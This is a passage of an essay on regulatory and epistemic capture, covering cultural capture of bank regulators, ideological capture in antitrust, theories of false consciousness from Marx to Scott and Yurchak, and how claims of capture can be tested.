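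The legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon argued in 2003 that this theory was too narrow. If companies gain by influencing regulators, they also gain by influencing judges, academics and voters, and they can do so by changing what people believe as well as what they are paid. Hanson and Yosifon called this deep capture. They focused especially on the belief that people's behaviour comes from free choice and owes little to circumstances. A customer who believes this will blame herself for a late fee before she blames the bank. Deep capture resembles Lukes's third dimension of power and is just as hard to test, because when an influence reaches everybody, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

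Andrea Saltelli and colleagues described a more gradual process in 2022. On the lower rungs of what they call an "epistemic ladder", lobbyists dispute the evidence for a particular rule. At the top, lobbyists help shape a worldview in which regulation looks unnecessary. A chemical company, for instance, might begin by attacking a study of one solvent and end by promoting the idea that companies with reputations to protect will police themselves. An official can respond to the attack by commissioning another study of the solvent, but that study can't show whether such companies will police themselves.

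The lobbyists in Li's ethnography of digital trade rules worked near the top of this ladder. But they built on ideas that policymakers already held, so it is hard to tell how much of the policymakers' outlook came from the industry.

### Bank regulators before 2008

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, arguing that its late fees on her credit card broke her state's law. Federal law let a bank follow the interest rules of the state where its card business was based, and Citibank had based its card business in South Dakota because the rules there suited it. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that defined late fees as "interest". Twenty-five states and several consumer groups supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the OCC's definition and ruled for Citibank.

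Kwak treats the case as one of many in which federal agencies gave banks what they wanted in the two decades before the financial crisis. He doubts that self-interest explains them all. Regulators also respond to the people they deal with. Kwak calls the result cultural capture because it works through shared but mostly unstated understandings of the world, and he describes three channels through which it happens.

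Group identity makes regulators more willing to accept a position from someone they regard as one of their own. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. People often moved between regulating banks and lobbying for them. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. When a team setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large bank in 2010, one of the bank's regular supervisors said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the supervisor for a member of the team.

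Status also influences people, even when it is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, players offered more money to those who had been labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the labels were effectively random. A regulator may likewise give extra weight to the views of a bank's lawyer who earns several times her salary. Kwak's third channel is relationships, since people tend to adopt the views of those they know socially, such as other parents at their children's school. An agency may also depend on an industry for information. Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) reports Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon's argument that agencies now depend on AI companies in this way.

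All three channels can affect whom a regulator believes without removing any concept from her mind. The OCC heard the case against its policies. When it proposed in 2003 to override more state laws, it received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the great majority opposed the plan. The OCC changed some details of the plan but kept its core.

Cultural capture could explain why the letters had so little effect, but so could the agencies' duties. Before 2010, protecting bank customers was not the main job of any federal agency. The OCC was responsible for keeping banks sound, and a profitable bank is less likely to fail. Even an official who had never met a banker socially might have favoured late fees because they added to bank profits.

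### Dutch supervisors and the word "we"

Kwak's experiments involved soldiers and quiz players. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, studied actual supervisors, who check that financial companies follow the rules. They sent an anonymous survey to all supervisory staff at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority. About half of Dutch supervisors come from the financial industry, and the average respondent had worked in it for 4.9 years.

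The survey measured how far supervisors identified with the financial sector, using questions such as whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult and whether they usually said "we" when talking about it. Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so time in finance accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in identification. Those who identified more with the sector also scored slightly lower on job performance. This link disappeared among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession, so Veltrop and de Haan recommend strengthening that identity through training and professional groups. They doubt that a waiting period between jobs would help much, because identification with finance was no weaker among people who had been supervisors for longer.

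They conclude that former industry employees are more lenient, but they did not measure leniency. Each supervisor predicted how her boss would rate her on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". If an agency had fully absorbed the banks' outlook, its most lenient supervisors might get the best marks. The ratings also correlated only weakly, again at 0.17, with the formal evaluations that some respondents reported. People who already felt at home in finance may have stayed in it longer, in which case the work did not create the attachment.

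An older study they cite, by Jeffrey Cohen, comes closer to measuring favouritism. Cohen examined decisions at the American communications regulator between 1955 and 1974 and found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more. But this doesn't show whether these commissioners believed in what they were doing or hoped to return to the industry.

### Which harms count in a merger

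Some experts who have never worked for an industry still use a test that suits it. For example, American antitrust law, which governs monopolies and mergers, relies on the consumer welfare standard. Officials using this standard judge a merger mainly by whether consumers will get lower prices and better products.

Suppose two supermarket chains want to carry out a merger that would lower their prices slightly, close one head office and put 2,000 people out of work. Under the standard, the lost jobs are not a reason to stop the merger. An employee who is about to lose her job can explain what is wrong with the plan, and everyone will understand her, but the officials reviewing it will treat her complaint as irrelevant. Bybee's memo put people who said they had been tortured in a similar position.

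Short, Hill and Brown (2025), in *What is Ideological Capture and How Do We Measure It?*, think the standard may be a case of ideological capture. A summary of their research on ProMarket's *Capture* page defines this as regulatory capture that works through experts who decide which goals and values regulators may consider, with no need for lobbying. To find out whether the experts' goals differ from the public's, the researchers surveyed about 2,100 Americans from a paid panel and about 100 antitrust lawyers, whom they recruited by email and Facebook advertisements.

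Respondents read that officials approve a merger if they expect it to benefit consumers, and do not usually consider effects on things like job security. They also read that some people think this approach benefits everyone and is fairly easy to enforce, while others find it too narrow. They then had to say whether the government should mainly consider consumers or give equal weight to consumers, workers, small businesses and local communities.

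More than half of the public, and more than half of the respondents in each political group, chose equal weight. Lawyers were 36 percentage points less likely to choose it than members of the public of the same party, age, gender, race and education. Because the survey included so few lawyers, the true gap could be about 12 points larger or smaller. Republicans were only 9 points less likely than Democrats to choose it.

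The two groups also held different beliefs about mergers. The table gives approximate figures, not adjusted for factors such as age and party.

| Opinion about mergers | Public | Antitrust lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that they lower prices | 22% | 32% |
| Agree that they improve quality | 28% | 41% |
| Disagree that they give companies too much political influence | 9% | 37% |
| Disagree that they create companies "too big to fail" | 13% | 43% |
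| Disagree that they give companies too much power over individual liberties | 13% | 46% |

After adjustment, the gaps on prices and quality were small enough to be due to chance, but the gaps in the last three rows were still between 25 and 29 points. Short and colleagues had wrongly expected lawyers to be more optimistic about the economic benefits. The lawyers differed mainly in worrying less about harms that the standard leaves out.

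The researchers also described several imaginary mergers with randomly varied effects, and asked whether the government should challenge each one. If a merger cut prices by 20 per cent, public support for challenging it fell by 8 points. If it cut the workforce by 5 per cent, support rose by 15 points, and a 20 per cent cut raised it by 26. The 20 per cent workforce cut raised support among the lawyers by about 14 points less than among the public. But the lawyers reacted more than the public did when the merging company was very large, which is surprising if their training has taught them to consider only prices.

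### What the gap shows

Short and colleagues have good evidence that antitrust lawyers and the public disagree, but several things besides capture could explain why. Lawyers may know more about what mergers do. When asked whether the government "should" challenge a merger, they may also answer according to current law rather than their own view of what the law ought to be. Lawyers also make money from mergers, and in a pilot survey 97 per cent of respondents said that mergers help the lawyers and bankers who negotiate them.

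The wording of the main question probably widened the gap. A lawyer who wants officials to give some weight to job losses but put consumers first had no suitable answer to choose. Someone with no background in the subject might choose "equal weight" simply because it sounds fair. But the public's answers were not random. Of 524 people who took two of the pilot surveys, in 2021 and 2023, about 82 per cent gave the same answer about the standard both times.

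Another of the study's results fits poorly with the idea that the public rejects the standard because of the harms it leaves out. People who thought that mergers threaten individual liberties were no more likely than others to want the standard replaced, although lawyers and the public disagreed most about this threat. Worry about political influence raised support for replacing the standard by only 6 points, about as much as doubts about prices or quality did. The belief that mergers make it harder to start a business had the largest effect, at 16 points.

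Other research suggests that the public's views are fairly close to those of experts. In *Who Wants to Break Up Big Firms?*, Perez-Truglia and Yusof (2026) told 4,000 American households about real antitrust cases and randomly varied the information they received. Learning a company's market share had no meaningful effect on people's demand for action against it, though experts had predicted one. People responded mainly to evidence of harm to consumers and, to a lesser extent, to signs of unfair competition. So the public seems to care about the harm measured by the standard, and about some other harms too.

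### The case for a narrow test

Defenders of the standard say that it protects the law from special interests. Ginsburg (2023), who joined the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 1983, calls its adoption a "hard-won victory for economic rationality and for the rule of law". Judges had previously treated antitrust as serving several conflicting goals. Dorsey, Rybnicek and Wright (2018) argue that the vaguer a standard is, the more companies gain by lobbying over how officials apply it. If officials may weigh jobs, small businesses and local communities as well as prices, a company can nearly always find an argument for its merger, such as a promise to keep a factory open in an important senator's state.

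Hovenkamp's *Antitrust Policy After Trump* (2026) lends this some support. It describes aggressive lobbying of the White House over a merger between Hewlett Packard and Juniper Networks, and argues that special interests have influenced antitrust enforcement under both Biden and Trump. But the lobbyists in that case did not need a vaguer standard, because they could bypass the officials who were applying the existing one.

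Hovenkamp also disputes that the focus on consumers is recent. In *Antitrust Populism* (2026), he points out that in 1911 the Supreme Court listed high prices, restricted output and poor quality as the evils of monopoly, and says it has stated such goals more than 70 times since. If he is right, the experts did not have to redefine harm in the 1970s, although they may have made judges apply an old definition more strictly.

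Critics reply that a clear test can still be the wrong one. In the Yale Law Journal, *The Twilight of the Technocrats’ Monopoly on Antitrust?* argues that consumer welfare covers "at most only a subset" of the harms that powerful businesses do, and criticises antitrust specialists for hardly acknowledging that anyone disputes the law's goals. A test that counted only layoffs would be just as clear as one that counted only prices, and perhaps as hard to lobby against, so clarity is a reason to keep the list of harms short but doesn't determine which harms should be on it.

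### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss object that people allege capture far more often than they show it. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes their book as trying to give substance to "a rather undisciplined political idea". In the book, they argue that anyone who alleges capture must first define the public interest in a form that evidence could prove wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

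Kwak admits that the first requirement is hard to meet in his own case. A financial crisis does not prove that deregulation was a bad decision when officials made it, even if it looks like a mistake afterwards. At the time, economists could plausibly argue that unrestricted late fees would make credit cheaper overall.

In antitrust, the dispute is mostly about the third requirement. Filippo Lancieri, Eric Posner and Luigi Zingales argue that unelected regulators and judges reduced enforcement without any popular demand for it, and that big business appears to have exercised influence behind the scenes. In their view, academic ideas mattered little except where they suited business. A reply on ProMarket objects that the three don't explain how business influenced antitrust institutions in the 1970s, or why it succeeded when other interest groups did not. Others attribute the same change to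 a scientific consensus among economists, as Bush, Glick and Lozada point out in *Antitrust's Right Turn in the Late 1970s* (2025).

Lobbying records give the business-influence account limited support. American data show no strong relationship between the concentration of an industry and the concentration of its lobbying spending, although there should be one if market power turned readily into political power. The largest companies also don't spend a significantly different share of extra revenue on lobbying than other companies do. These figures cannot rule out capture through shared outlook, since an industry that had already persuaded the experts might not need to spend more. But if capture is consistent with both high and low spending, the amount spent can't be evidence for it either.

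Kwak concedes that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided what a regulator did, because a person's beliefs always have several possible explanations. He still thinks agencies should guard against it, because otherwise they would be protected only from bribery. This is a good argument for precautions, such as making sure regulators regularly hear from bank customers, but it gives no grounds for saying that a particular regulator holds her views because of the people she associates with.

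A regulator who identifies with one side is not necessarily wrong. Kwak suggests that people who join the Environmental Protection Agency usually see themselves as protectors of the environment, and some critics say that environmental groups have captured the agency. *In Defense of the Revolving Door* (Wang, 2026) reviews an attempt to apply cultural capture to immigration law and notes that the word "capture" implies that the preferences of regulated parties are an illegitimate basis for policy. In immigration law those parties include immigrants, and an official who comes to see a rule from their side may learn something about it that her colleagues have missed.

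## Whether subordinate groups accept the ideas that keep them subordinate

Many social theorists have believed that badly paid workers, and people whom their society treats as inferior, accept the ideas that justify their position. They have used this to explain why very unequal societies are usually calm. Such acceptance would be stranger than a regulator coming to see banking as bankers do, because the regulator loses very little by it.

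Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in *The German Ideology* in the mid-1840s: "The ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." They argued that the class that owns the means of material production also controls the means of mental production, such as printing presses and schools, so people who own neither are, "generally speaking", subject to its ideas. Marx gave an example in a letter of 1870. English workers thought of themselves as members of the ruling nation and hated Irish workers for driving down wages, which gave them less reason to blame their employers. Marx believed that the press, the pulpit and the comic papers kept this hatred alive.

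Engels used the phrase "false consciousness" in an 1893 letter to describe a thinker who doesn't know his own motives. Later Marxists gave it the broader meaning it has now, a mistaken belief about one's own situation that helps those who benefit from that situation.

### Gramsci's contradictory worker

In his *Prison Notebooks*, written in Mussolini's jails, the Italian Communist leader Antonio Gramsci asked why workers in Western Europe had not followed the Russians into revolution. His answer was hegemony, or rule by consent, which a ruling class achieves through "intellectual and moral leadership", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* puts it. Churches, schools and newspapers win people's consent, and the state keeps force in reserve for those who withhold it. The ruling class also has to make real concessions, so people's consent is partly a reasonable response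 to what they get.

Gramsci held that everyone is a philosopher of a sort, with a "spontaneous philosophy" contained in language, common sense and popular religion, and he did not think that workers simply believed what they were told. But common sense is a jumble of ideas from different periods. Acaroglu (2022), in *Antonio Gramsci*, explains that more advanced philosophy differs from common sense by being coherent and critical.

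In his notebooks, Gramsci describes a worker with two outlooks. One is implicit in what he does and unites him with his workmates. He inherited the other from the past and repeats it without examining it. Such a man might say that people get what they deserve in life, and then help his workmates slow down the production line because the rate is unfair. Gramsci thought this contradiction could leave a person unable to decide or act. It also gives a critic something to build on, since the worker's actions already imply part of the criticism.

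Some evidence supports Gramsci's account. The sociologist Michael Mann reviewed British and American surveys in 1970 and found that many working-class people agreed with general statements in favour of the existing order but were much more critical when asked about their own daily lives. But Gramsci's account is too flexible, because it can explain a worker's deference to his employer by his inherited outlook and his rebellion by the other one.

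### A quiet valley in Appalachia

The political scientist John Gaventa, a student of Steven Lukes, looked for evidence to distinguish these possibilities. His book *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is about the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. In the late 1880s a British-owned company bought most of the valley's land. Some eighty years later, outsiders still owned the coal and residents were very poor, but hardly any of them complained.

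Gaventa traced their silence to the valley's history rather than to contentment or a naturally passive mountain character. In the early 1930s, some of the miners joined a radical union and went on strike. The coal companies and local officials crushed the strike with evictions, arrests and violence. Gaventa argued that defeats like this one taught people to expect defeat. They stopped raising their grievances, and in time many stopped believing that anyone could change their situation. His account supplies a mechanism that critics have found missing in Lukes. People who lose open conflicts come to keep issues off the agenda themselves, and their long silence then affects what their children think possible.

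His most striking evidence concerns the miners' own union. In 1969 Joseph "Jock" Yablonski ran against its president, Tony Boyle, whom he accused of corruption. Yablonski lost, and weeks later gunmen murdered him, his wife and his daughter. Officials of the union district that included the valley had helped arrange the killings, and a jury later convicted Boyle of ordering them. When the federal government supervised a new election in 1972, reformers won nationally, but most miners in that district still voted for Boyle.

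Gaventa read this loyalty as a result of long powerlessness, but fear and dependence could also explain much of it. Retired miners depended on the union for their pensions, and many worried that new leaders would endanger them. In the early 1970s, with some outside help, residents of the area began to challenge the low taxes on coal land and the damage from strip mining. Gaventa's theory predicts such challenges when power weakens, but one would also expect them if people had been angry all along and waiting for a safer moment.

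### A motive to defend the system

In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, a different explanation of why people might accept their own subordination. They suggested that people want to think well of themselves and their group, and also want to believe that their social order is fair. A rich man can satisfy all of these wishes at once. A poor woman who thinks that society rewards merit has to think less of herself, but the belief may still comfort her, because a just society is less frightening to live in than an unjust one.

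The boldest version of the theory came from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who suffer most from a system but go along with it might defend it more strongly than anyone else, because they have the most discomfort to resolve. Jost (2019), in *A quarter century of system justification theory*, recalls survey evidence for this idea that he and his colleagues published in 2003. In American national surveys, some disadvantaged groups were more likely than others to trust the government and to think economic inequality legitimate and necessary. More than 80 per cent of the poorest respondents to one question agreed that large differences in income are needed to get people to work hard. Low-income and African American respondents were also more willing to limit people's right to criticise the government. If this were a general pattern, it would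 be close to a pure case of epistemic capture, because the people with the most reason to criticise the system would be helping to restrict criticism.

Experiments also support the theory. Jost lists 38, published between 2005 and 2017, in which criticism of a system or a threat to it made people more inclined to defend it. In one, Canadians who had read that their society was deteriorating became more likely to see the current share of women in politics as desirable. Other evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups*, which drew on 715,721 online participants in 14 nations, found that members of disadvantaged groups tended to favour the more advantaged group on this test.

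These results fall far short of showing consent. A defensive reaction in a laboratory may fade within a day, and Jost himself expects criticism to weaken people's faith in a system in the long run. A quick association between "rich" and "good" might show only that someone knows what her society admires.

### Brandt's test

The survey findings were easier to check, and they have not held up well. In *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, Brandt (2013) used data from 151,794 respondents to two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. The bold version of the theory predicts that people with lower status will see their social systems as more legitimate than people with higher status do. On average, the difference was close to zero or in the opposite direction. The predicted difference also did not appear reliably in countries with high inequality or extensive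 civil liberties, where it should be most likely according to the theory.

Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, then collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, with the best-off people in their country at the top, and rated how fair society was and how much they trusted the government and other institutions. People on the top rung scored about 15 per cent of the scale higher on these measures of legitimacy than people on the bottom rung. The estimated relationship was positive in every country. Most of the samples consisted of students, and none came from Africa, but about a third of the participants placed themselves in the lower half of the ladder.

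Later studies mostly agree. *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that people of higher objective status supported the system more, using data on 24,009 people in 42 countries. It also found that people on both the left and the right defended the system more when their own party was in power. A 28-nation survey of 48,802 people had seemed to support the original idea, but *Re-Examining Buchel et al.’s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis* (Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and often found the opposite, even in very unequal societies. Inequality did sometimes narrow the gap in support between high-status and low-status people.

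Jost replies that he never expected the disadvantaged to defend the system more in ordinary circumstances, because self-interest and loyalty to their own group make this less likely. He complains that Brandt extended the hypothesis to gender and education, which the original research did not cover. He thinks researchers need to explain why working-class people support the status quo as much as everyone else, or almost as much. This is a fair reading of the 2003 paper, which contained the same warning, but it makes the claim much weaker. People of different classes share schools, newspapers and a government, and most benefit from them, so similar opinions are not surprising. Support isn't high either. On the main scale used by Brandt and colleagues, with statements such as "In general, I find society to be fair", the average answer leaned slightly towards disagreement.

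Researchers can also misread survey support for an ideal as approval of society as it is. A cleaner who agrees that hard work should lead to success may be defending her society, or she may be stating a standard that she thinks it fails to meet. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that Americans of every status endorsed such ideals more as descriptions of how things should be than as defences of how they are. Low-status people were more likely to notice the gap between the ideals and reality, and they were less satisfied with the American system.

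Part of the theory may still hold in special conditions. Valdes (2025), in *Across borders and time*, followed New Zealanders through their 2023 general election. Support for the system generally rose and fell with people's interests. But among disadvantaged people whose side had lost, a sense that the system was under threat explained continued support better than optimism about the future did. *Social position and economic system justification in Canada* suggests that the consequences of dissent matter, since a privileged person can often safely reject a system that a marginalised person has to live with. If so, much of the explanation would again lie in people's incentives.

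### A doctrine for the people at the top

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner had made a broader objection before most of this research began. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), they accepted that societies often have a dominant set of ideas but denied that these ideas do much to keep the lower classes subordinate. They thought it was mainly the dominant class that believed them.

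Their clearest case is medieval Europe. Landowning families needed their children to accept arranged marriages and inheritance by the eldest son, so that estates stayed in one piece. The Church's teaching on marriage and the code of honour helped to secure that acceptance. The peasants had no estates to pass on. Many rarely heard a proper sermon, and their religion included much that the clergy would have called superstition. They worked for their lord because they needed land to live on and because he had armed men.

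Abercrombie and his colleagues made a similar argument about early capitalism, when the middle classes believed in thrift and individual effort but many workers had their own culture. They argued that although schools and broadcasting could carry ideas to everybody by the late twentieth century, the dominant ideas had become inconsistent by then, and large companies no longer depended on heirs with the right beliefs. In their view, workers kept working because of what Marx had called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations, meaning that people who don't work don't get paid.

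This argument depends on patchy evidence about what medieval peasants thought, since few of them could write. It also treats a common culture as weak because it is inconsistent, whereas Gramsci expected inconsistency. But it is a useful correction to the usual picture, in which the powerful make up doctrines for others to believe. Regulators and antitrust lawyers fit the argument quite well, because they seem to have absorbed the doctrines of their fields more thoroughly than the public has.

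### What people say offstage

The political scientist James Scott thought that scholars had overestimated how far subordinate groups accept the ideas that keep them subordinate, because they had relied too much on what those groups say in front of the powerful. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he calls the open dealings between subordinates and the people who dominate them the public transcript. The hidden transcript is what subordinates say and do among themselves when the powerful can't hear them. The powerful have a hidden transcript too, which includes what they say to each other but not in front of their servants.

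One of Scott's examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South. Mary Livermore, a white governess from New England, knew her as quiet and deferential. After the master beat Aggy's daughter and left the kitchen, Aggy told Livermore in furious detail about the day of vengeance she expected God to bring on white people. The master would have seen only the deference, and so would a historian who relied on his papers.

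Scott had seen a milder version himself when he lived in a Malay rice-growing village in the late 1970s. Combine harvesters had taken away much of the paid work that poor villagers depended on. The poor were polite in front of rich farmers, but among themselves they called the same men stingy and said the rich had abandoned their obligations.

Scott distinguishes two versions of false consciousness. In the thick version, subordinate people believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they are only resigned to their position, because they believe it is natural and inevitable. Scott thinks the thick version is untenable, and he rejects the thin one too, though he finds it plausible. People who had never known a society without lords still imagined one, in stories, carnivals and prophecies that reversed the social order. Their outward acceptance of the ruling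 ideas could also be tactical. Russian peasants who attacked their landlords often claimed that the tsar had secretly ordered it, which was safer than declaring themselves rebels, whether or not they believed the claim.

He allows for some exceptions. People may accept a hierarchy when they expect to rise in it, as young men do where the old rule the young. They may also come to accept it if those in power watch them constantly and isolate them from one another, as in some prison camps, because they then have nobody to share a hidden transcript with.

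Scott's evidence has its own bias. Livermore published her account decades after the event, and witnesses are more likely to remember and record a speech like Aggy's than an afternoon when the servants said nothing about their master. People also perform for their friends, and a labourer who grumbles with the others may privately think that his employer is all right. If scholars treat every deferential remark as pretence, Scott's theory becomes as hard to refute as the one he attacks. Still, his cases show that quiet behaviour in public is very poor evidence of consent. Where there is a record of what subordinate people said among themselves, they could often describe their situation quite well.

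### When nobody gains by acting alone

It may seem odd that people who can see they are badly treated put up with it when they greatly outnumber those who benefit. The philosophers Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), and Joseph Heath, in essays published around 2000, argue that false beliefs are not needed to explain this. Each person may be acting sensibly, given what the others are likely to do.

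Suppose 1,000 miners are considering a strike. If at least 600 join, the strike will succeed and raise every miner's pay by $500 a year, whether or not they joined. Each striker loses $100 in wages, so if they all strike, each is $400 better off. But one miner's decision changes the outcome only if exactly 599 of the others join. If *p* is the chance of that, striking gains her 500*p* dollars on average and costs her $100, so she benefits only if *p* is more than one in five. With 999 other miners making up their own minds, *p* is likely to be far smaller. She therefore stays at work, and the others do the same because they face the same choice.

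This is different from preference falsification, because even if the miners all said openly that the pay is unfair, each would still have the same incentives to keep working. Telling them they are exploited would not help either, because they already know. A union might help by paying strikers or making life unpleasant for those who keep working.

Heath uses Davidson's principle of charity to criticise theorists of ideology for often calling people confused without first looking for an explanation that doesn't assume confusion. Rosen objects that a false belief among the poor may well help an unequal society to last, but it doesn't follow that the society produces the belief for that reason. Biologists can explain useful traits by natural selection, but theorists of ideology have no equally good account of how useful illusions arise.

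The collective-action explanation works best where resistance takes effort or carries risk and everybody shares the benefit. It works less well for opinions, since a poor man who tells an anonymous survey that the rich deserve their money avoids neither by saying so. It also takes people's goals as given, so it cannot explain why some workers wanted higher pay while others wanted to own the mine. Nor can it fully explain Gaventa's valley if people there really had stopped imagining that the company's control of the land could end.

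### Raising a hand in Leningrad

In both Scott's account and Kuran's, people know what they think and hide it. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, found that this does not describe late Soviet life very well. His book *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005) is about the last generation to grow up under Soviet rule, and draws on interviews and on letters and diaries from the time.

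Stalin had acted as the final editor of official language, publicly correcting other people's statements of doctrine. After his death in 1953, nobody had the authority to do that, and the safest way to write a speech was to copy phrases from earlier ones. By the 1970s, official texts were so standardised that writers could assemble them from ready-made blocks. Yurchak describes a young official in the Komsomol, the Communist youth organisation, who learned to write speeches by borrowing from his predecessors' speeches.

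At Komsomol meetings, members read books or chatted until they heard the question "Who is in favour?", then raised their hands. Yurchak denies that they were either expressing support or lying. The vote had become a ritual in which the resolution's literal meaning hardly mattered to anybody, and taking part showed that one was a normal member of the group. In return, people could get on with things that mattered to them, some of which, such as amateur rock concerts, the Komsomol itself sponsored.

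Many of these people found the official speeches empty but sincerely valued equality, education and helping one another, which they thought of as socialist values. They were not secret opponents of socialism. They used the state's language but gave it meanings that officials had not intended. Orwell's Party expected people who spoke only in its phrases to think only its thoughts. The Soviet state controlled public wording about as closely as any government has, and as a result an observer could learn very little from that wording about what people thought.

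The ritual still made criticism harder. People had no accepted way to say in public that the economy was failing and expect colleagues to discuss it. Many of Yurchak's subjects regarded dissidents, who took the official words literally and denounced them as lies, as irrelevant or slightly odd. Even people who shared some of a dissident's opinions might not listen to him, however clearly he stated his complaint. When Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms allowed open discussion in the late 1980s, people took it up very quickly. Yurchak found that his subjects could not imagine the system's collapse before it began, but were not surprised once it did. They were mostly educated city people remembering their youth, and a farm worker or a convinced Party member might have told him something different.

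### Resignation without consent

Very little of this evidence supports the thick version of false consciousness, and a dominant system doesn't seem able to make most of the people it harms believe in it. Low-status people do not generally rate their societies as fairer than high-status people do. Where observers have learned what subordinate people say out of the hearing of those in power, they have often found well-developed criticism.

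There is better evidence for a narrower kind of resignation. The Soviet citizens could see what was wrong with their system but could not picture its end, and Gaventa describes something similar in the valley. Jost quotes Gramsci's remark that most people "hesitate and lose heart" when they think about radical change, because they can imagine the present being torn apart but not what would replace it. Such people can put up with a system without approving of it. In the 30-country study, people who expected inequalities of power and status to last thought the system less legitimate, and this was also true of people of low status.

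Resignation of this kind is often just a correct estimate of the odds. A miner who expects a strike to fail because the last one did has learned something true about her employer. Resignation becomes epistemic capture when people keep the estimate after the conditions that made it correct have changed, or when those who have given up on change stop passing their complaints on to their children.

The evidence is also consistent with a form of capture that affects whether criticism is heard more than what people think. Dominant groups control many of the places where a complaint must be made to count, such as courts, official meetings and newspapers. If Abercrombie and his colleagues are right, the people who run these places are also the most likely to believe the dominant ideas. Criticism can then be common in kitchens and canteens but rare where anyone could act on it. To find out whether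 this has happened, an investigator would have to compare what people say in the two kinds of place, because surveys of how fair people think society is don't measure this difference.

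## How a claim of capture can be tested

Marcuse's and Gramsci's theories could explain whatever people did, so nothing people did could count as evidence against the theories. Ordinary arguments can have the same problem. Suppose a consultant says that years of working to performance targets have left a hospital's nurses unable to see what is wrong with the targets. A nurse replies that she has thought about the targets and believes they cut waiting times. If the consultant treats her reply as a symptom of that inability, agreement and disagreement both count in favour of the claim, so her answer cannot test it.

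An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If 90 per cent of nurses who had lost the ability to criticise the targets would defend them, and so would 90 per cent of those who had kept it, the consultant would learn nothing about a nurse's ability from hearing her defend them. If only 30 per cent of those who had kept the ability would defend the targets, hearing a nurse do so would triple the odds that she had lost it. To estimate the percentage for nurses who had kept the ability, the consultant would have to talk to nurses who have never worked under targets.

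The philosopher Raymond Geuss made a similar demand of the Frankfurt School, the group of German social theorists that included Marcuse. In a 1981 book quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), he explains that these theorists criticised ideologies for being delusions and not merely for being unpleasant. Calling an ideology a delusion is a claim to knowledge, so "we would like to know under what conditions it would be falsified".

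### Mannheim's paradox

Anyone who says that a whole society has lost the ability to criticise should explain how she kept her own. The sociologist Karl Mannheim struggled with this problem in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). According to *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia*, he distinguished two kinds of accusation. The first concerns particular claims, as when a union doubts an employer's profit figures. Both sides still share standards of evidence, so an accountant can check the figures. The second concerns an opponent's whole way of thinking, including the categories he reasons with, and the two sides may then have no shared standard for settling the dispute.

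Marxists had made the second accusation against the middle classes. By Mannheim's time every political group was making it against its opponents, including Marxists. Mannheim thought an honest analyst had to apply it to her own views too. But if social position shapes all social and political thought, it also shapes that claim. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in *Ideology as a Cultural System*, called this Mannheim's Paradox, and thought it had driven Mannheim into a relativism he found uncomfortable.

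Mannheim called his answer relationism. He held that knowledge tied to a social position is still knowledge, and that some positions give a better view of a subject than others. A postmaster and an auditor each see part of what happens in a post office branch, and someone who listens to both can learn more than either knows. Mannheim hoped that intellectuals, who came from several classes and belonged firmly to none, could combine such partial views.

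This conclusion was convenient for a professor. Geertz quotes the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought that intellectuals had an ideology of their own, which exaggerated the social pressure to conform and played down the institutions that protect freedom. People with that ideology would readily believe a theory of epistemic capture.

Max Horkheimer, a leading member of the Frankfurt School, complained in *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930) that Mannheim had turned a charge against particular ideas into a general charge of false consciousness. A charge that applies to everyone doesn't help identify whose thinking has gone wrong.

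The paradox refutes only claims of total capture. Ng (2025) points out that a critique of ideology always belongs to the society it criticises, much as philosophers have to use reason when they criticise reason. The critic needs only some of her thinking to be sound. Alan Bates, for example, ran a Post Office branch on the Post Office's own system and could still doubt the figure it gave.

A critic may claim to be exempt from capture if she can explain why. She might have kept her own records, worked in another country or read an internal memo, and other people can check whether that would have made a difference. They have no reason to believe her if she can say only that she is harder to fool than they are.

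### The same charge from every side

People of very different politics accuse one another of this kind of blindness. In *The Insidious Ambiguity of "Ideology"*, McGrath (2025) distinguishes three traditions of using the word "ideology". Marxists use it for rationalisations that serve someone's interests, a second tradition uses it for the pseudoscientific zeal of totalitarian movements, and social scientists use it for political outlooks in general. Someone who mixes these meanings can show that a person has a political outlook and leave the audience thinking that the person is a fanatic.

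Geertz found this in *The American Business Creed*, a study of businessmen's beliefs. The book tells readers that nobody should feel aggrieved if his views are called an ideology, but then lists bias, oversimplification and emotive language as the main features of ideologies.

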